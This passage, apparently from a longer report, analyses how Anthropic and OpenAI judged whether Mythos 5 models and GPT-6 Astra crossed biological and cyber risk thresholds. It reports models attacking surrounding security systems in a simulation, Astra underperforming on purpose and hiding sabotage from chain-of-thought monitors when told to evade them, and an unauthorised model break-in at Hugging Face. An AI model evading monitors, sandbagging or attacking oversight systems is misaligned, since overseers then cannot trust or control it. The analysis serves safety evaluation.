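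The highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Anthropic found that the model supported literature reviews and computer analysis very well but overestimated how new its ideas were. Teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's ability. A determined group might fix those problems, so they are weaker evidence of a limit on the model's ability than its errors of judgment.

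Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold but wanted to know what higher score would have meant that it had. This is a strong objection, because each model can improve a little on the last and remain below a limit that was never stated. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that an average feasibility of 6 out of 10 would count as crossing the threshold, readers could compare the result with that figure. Mowshowitz also doubts that the current method would predict when someone will find a way around the models' weaknesses.

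### How strong are the objections to these judgments?

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold. But they objected that the judgment relied on too few experts, that one automated test might have drawn out too little of the model's capabilities, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

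The number of experts matters because the threshold concerns what a capable team could achieve, while a small panel may miss the model's best work. Suppose that one expert in five would get a world-leading insight from a model. A panel of three, as in chemistry, would have a 51% chance of including none of those experts:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

It would take 14 experts to bring that chance below 5%. The experts' ratings also differed widely. One chemist found the model no help, while two others found it as helpful as a knowledgeable colleague. An average of three such scores is a weak measure of the model, and part of the difference may come from the experts' skill in using it.

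The objection about elicitation concerns the RNA test. Human participants had two to three hours, while each model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. At Anthropic's launch price for Mythos 5, a million output tokens cost $50, considerably less than several hours of a specialist's time. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

Anthropic ran a second version of the test with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and reports that Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This suggests the basic test had not reached the model's limit, although the earlier attempts may have helped more than the extra time and tokens. A higher score would probably not have changed the decision, because Anthropic based it mainly on the weaknesses that experts saw.

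The criticism that there was no outside assessment is harder to answer. Outside specialists helped produce some of the evidence, including the exercise that compared generalists with specialists, but Anthropic decided what the evidence meant. For other risks, such as those from autonomous models, Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of the model. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but did not. When a judgment depends on interpreting a few expert opinions, a second group with access to the same unpublished material could at least check whether it reaches the same conclusion.

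Another objection is that the burden of evidence favours finding that a threshold has not been crossed. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, points out that a developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to declare a threshold crossed, but only one missing part to deny it. Suppose a project has five essential stages, and evaluators are 90% confident that the model can replace the specialist at each one. If the stages are independent, the probability that it can do so at all five stages is 59%. A developer that required near certainty would report no crossing, while one that applied the standard used for Opus 4 would add safeguards long before the probability reached 59%.

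The post proposes warning levels based on measurable results, such as how long people take with the model or how much an expert has to correct. Choosing the levels would still require judgment, but a developer would have to choose them before seeing the results, and people outside the company would know which protections to expect. For Mythos 5, by contrast, Anthropic chose the added protections at its own discretion and later narrowed them.

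### Astra's 25 days from suspicion to finding

OpenAI used "cannot rule out" as a temporary status. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

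OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. It isolated test environments, restricted network access, strengthened protection of the parameters and monitored all uses of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra, but only work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

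Expert-led tests provided more direct evidence. Astra built an attack against a hardened browser, and the attack could run commands on the computer once someone opened a file. Astra also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI could settle the question in under four weeks partly because testers can safely check on their own machines whether a software attack works. Nobody can check a design for a new pathogen that way. "Cannot rule out" therefore led to a finding for Astra but remained a standing assumption for Claude.

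The published evidence fits some parts of the definition better than others. The threshold refers to many hardened critical systems, whereas OpenAI's examples come from a browser and an operating system. The threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI reports that no person needs to guide each step. If an expert selected the target, prepared the tools and restarted a failed run, the model would fit OpenAI's description but perhaps not meet the threshold. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how much its experts intervened. This doubt is less important after AISI's later test, in which Astra, given only an objective, took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run.

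### Why does the user's skill matter less for Astra?

If a model can complete an attack by itself, an expert has little left to add. The figures in this comparison are invented.

| Chance of a successful attack | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Model that needs guidance | 2% | 40% |
| Model that can work alone | 50% | 60% |

With the first model, the expert is 20 times as likely to succeed as the novice, so a threshold about novices and one about experts could give opposite results. With the second, the expert is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed, so a test of the model alone shows roughly what anyone with the same tools and access could achieve, provided they can set the right objective.

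Users still differ in whether they meet those conditions. A novice may not have a suitable scaffold or enough money for long runs, and may be unable to get a version of the model without safeguards. Access matters more than before, and skill less. If OpenAI had judged Astra by what a novice could do with full access and prepared tools, it would probably have reached the same result. If it had judged the default product as ordinary users use it, it would have taken refusals and monitoring into account, and Astra might well have fallen below Critical.

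There may also be no malicious user, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore set out to prevent both misuse of Astra and unauthorised actions by the model itself, which assumptions about an attacker's skill or budget don't cover.

### How could OpenAI release a Critical model?

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. To limit misuse, OpenAI combined the stronger refusals and trusted access described earlier with classifiers and account monitoring. It also let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

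OpenAI changed Astra's training to reduce unauthorised actions and tested whether the model would break rules to complete a task. In one simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving very hard problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so the difference probably came from training. However, a simulation may not include every situation that could lead a model to break rules in real use.

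OpenAI also added controls during development. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until it had stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. These controls matter because developers often test models with safeguards removed, and the finished product's refusals offer no protection during those tests.

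The evidence that the safeguards are sufficient is weaker than the evidence that Astra is dangerous, because a working attack proves an ability, while a safeguard that has survived every attempt so far may fail against the next one. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. However, OpenAI found no sign that the model concealed reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra broke fewer rules overall.

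OpenAI could classify Astra without specifying the user's skill, but judging the safeguards requires a reference actor who would try to defeat them. A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop a group that can open many accounts, buy stolen access and spend months looking for a jailbreak. OpenAI's announcements do not specify a budget or length of time for the attackers that the safeguards have to withstand.
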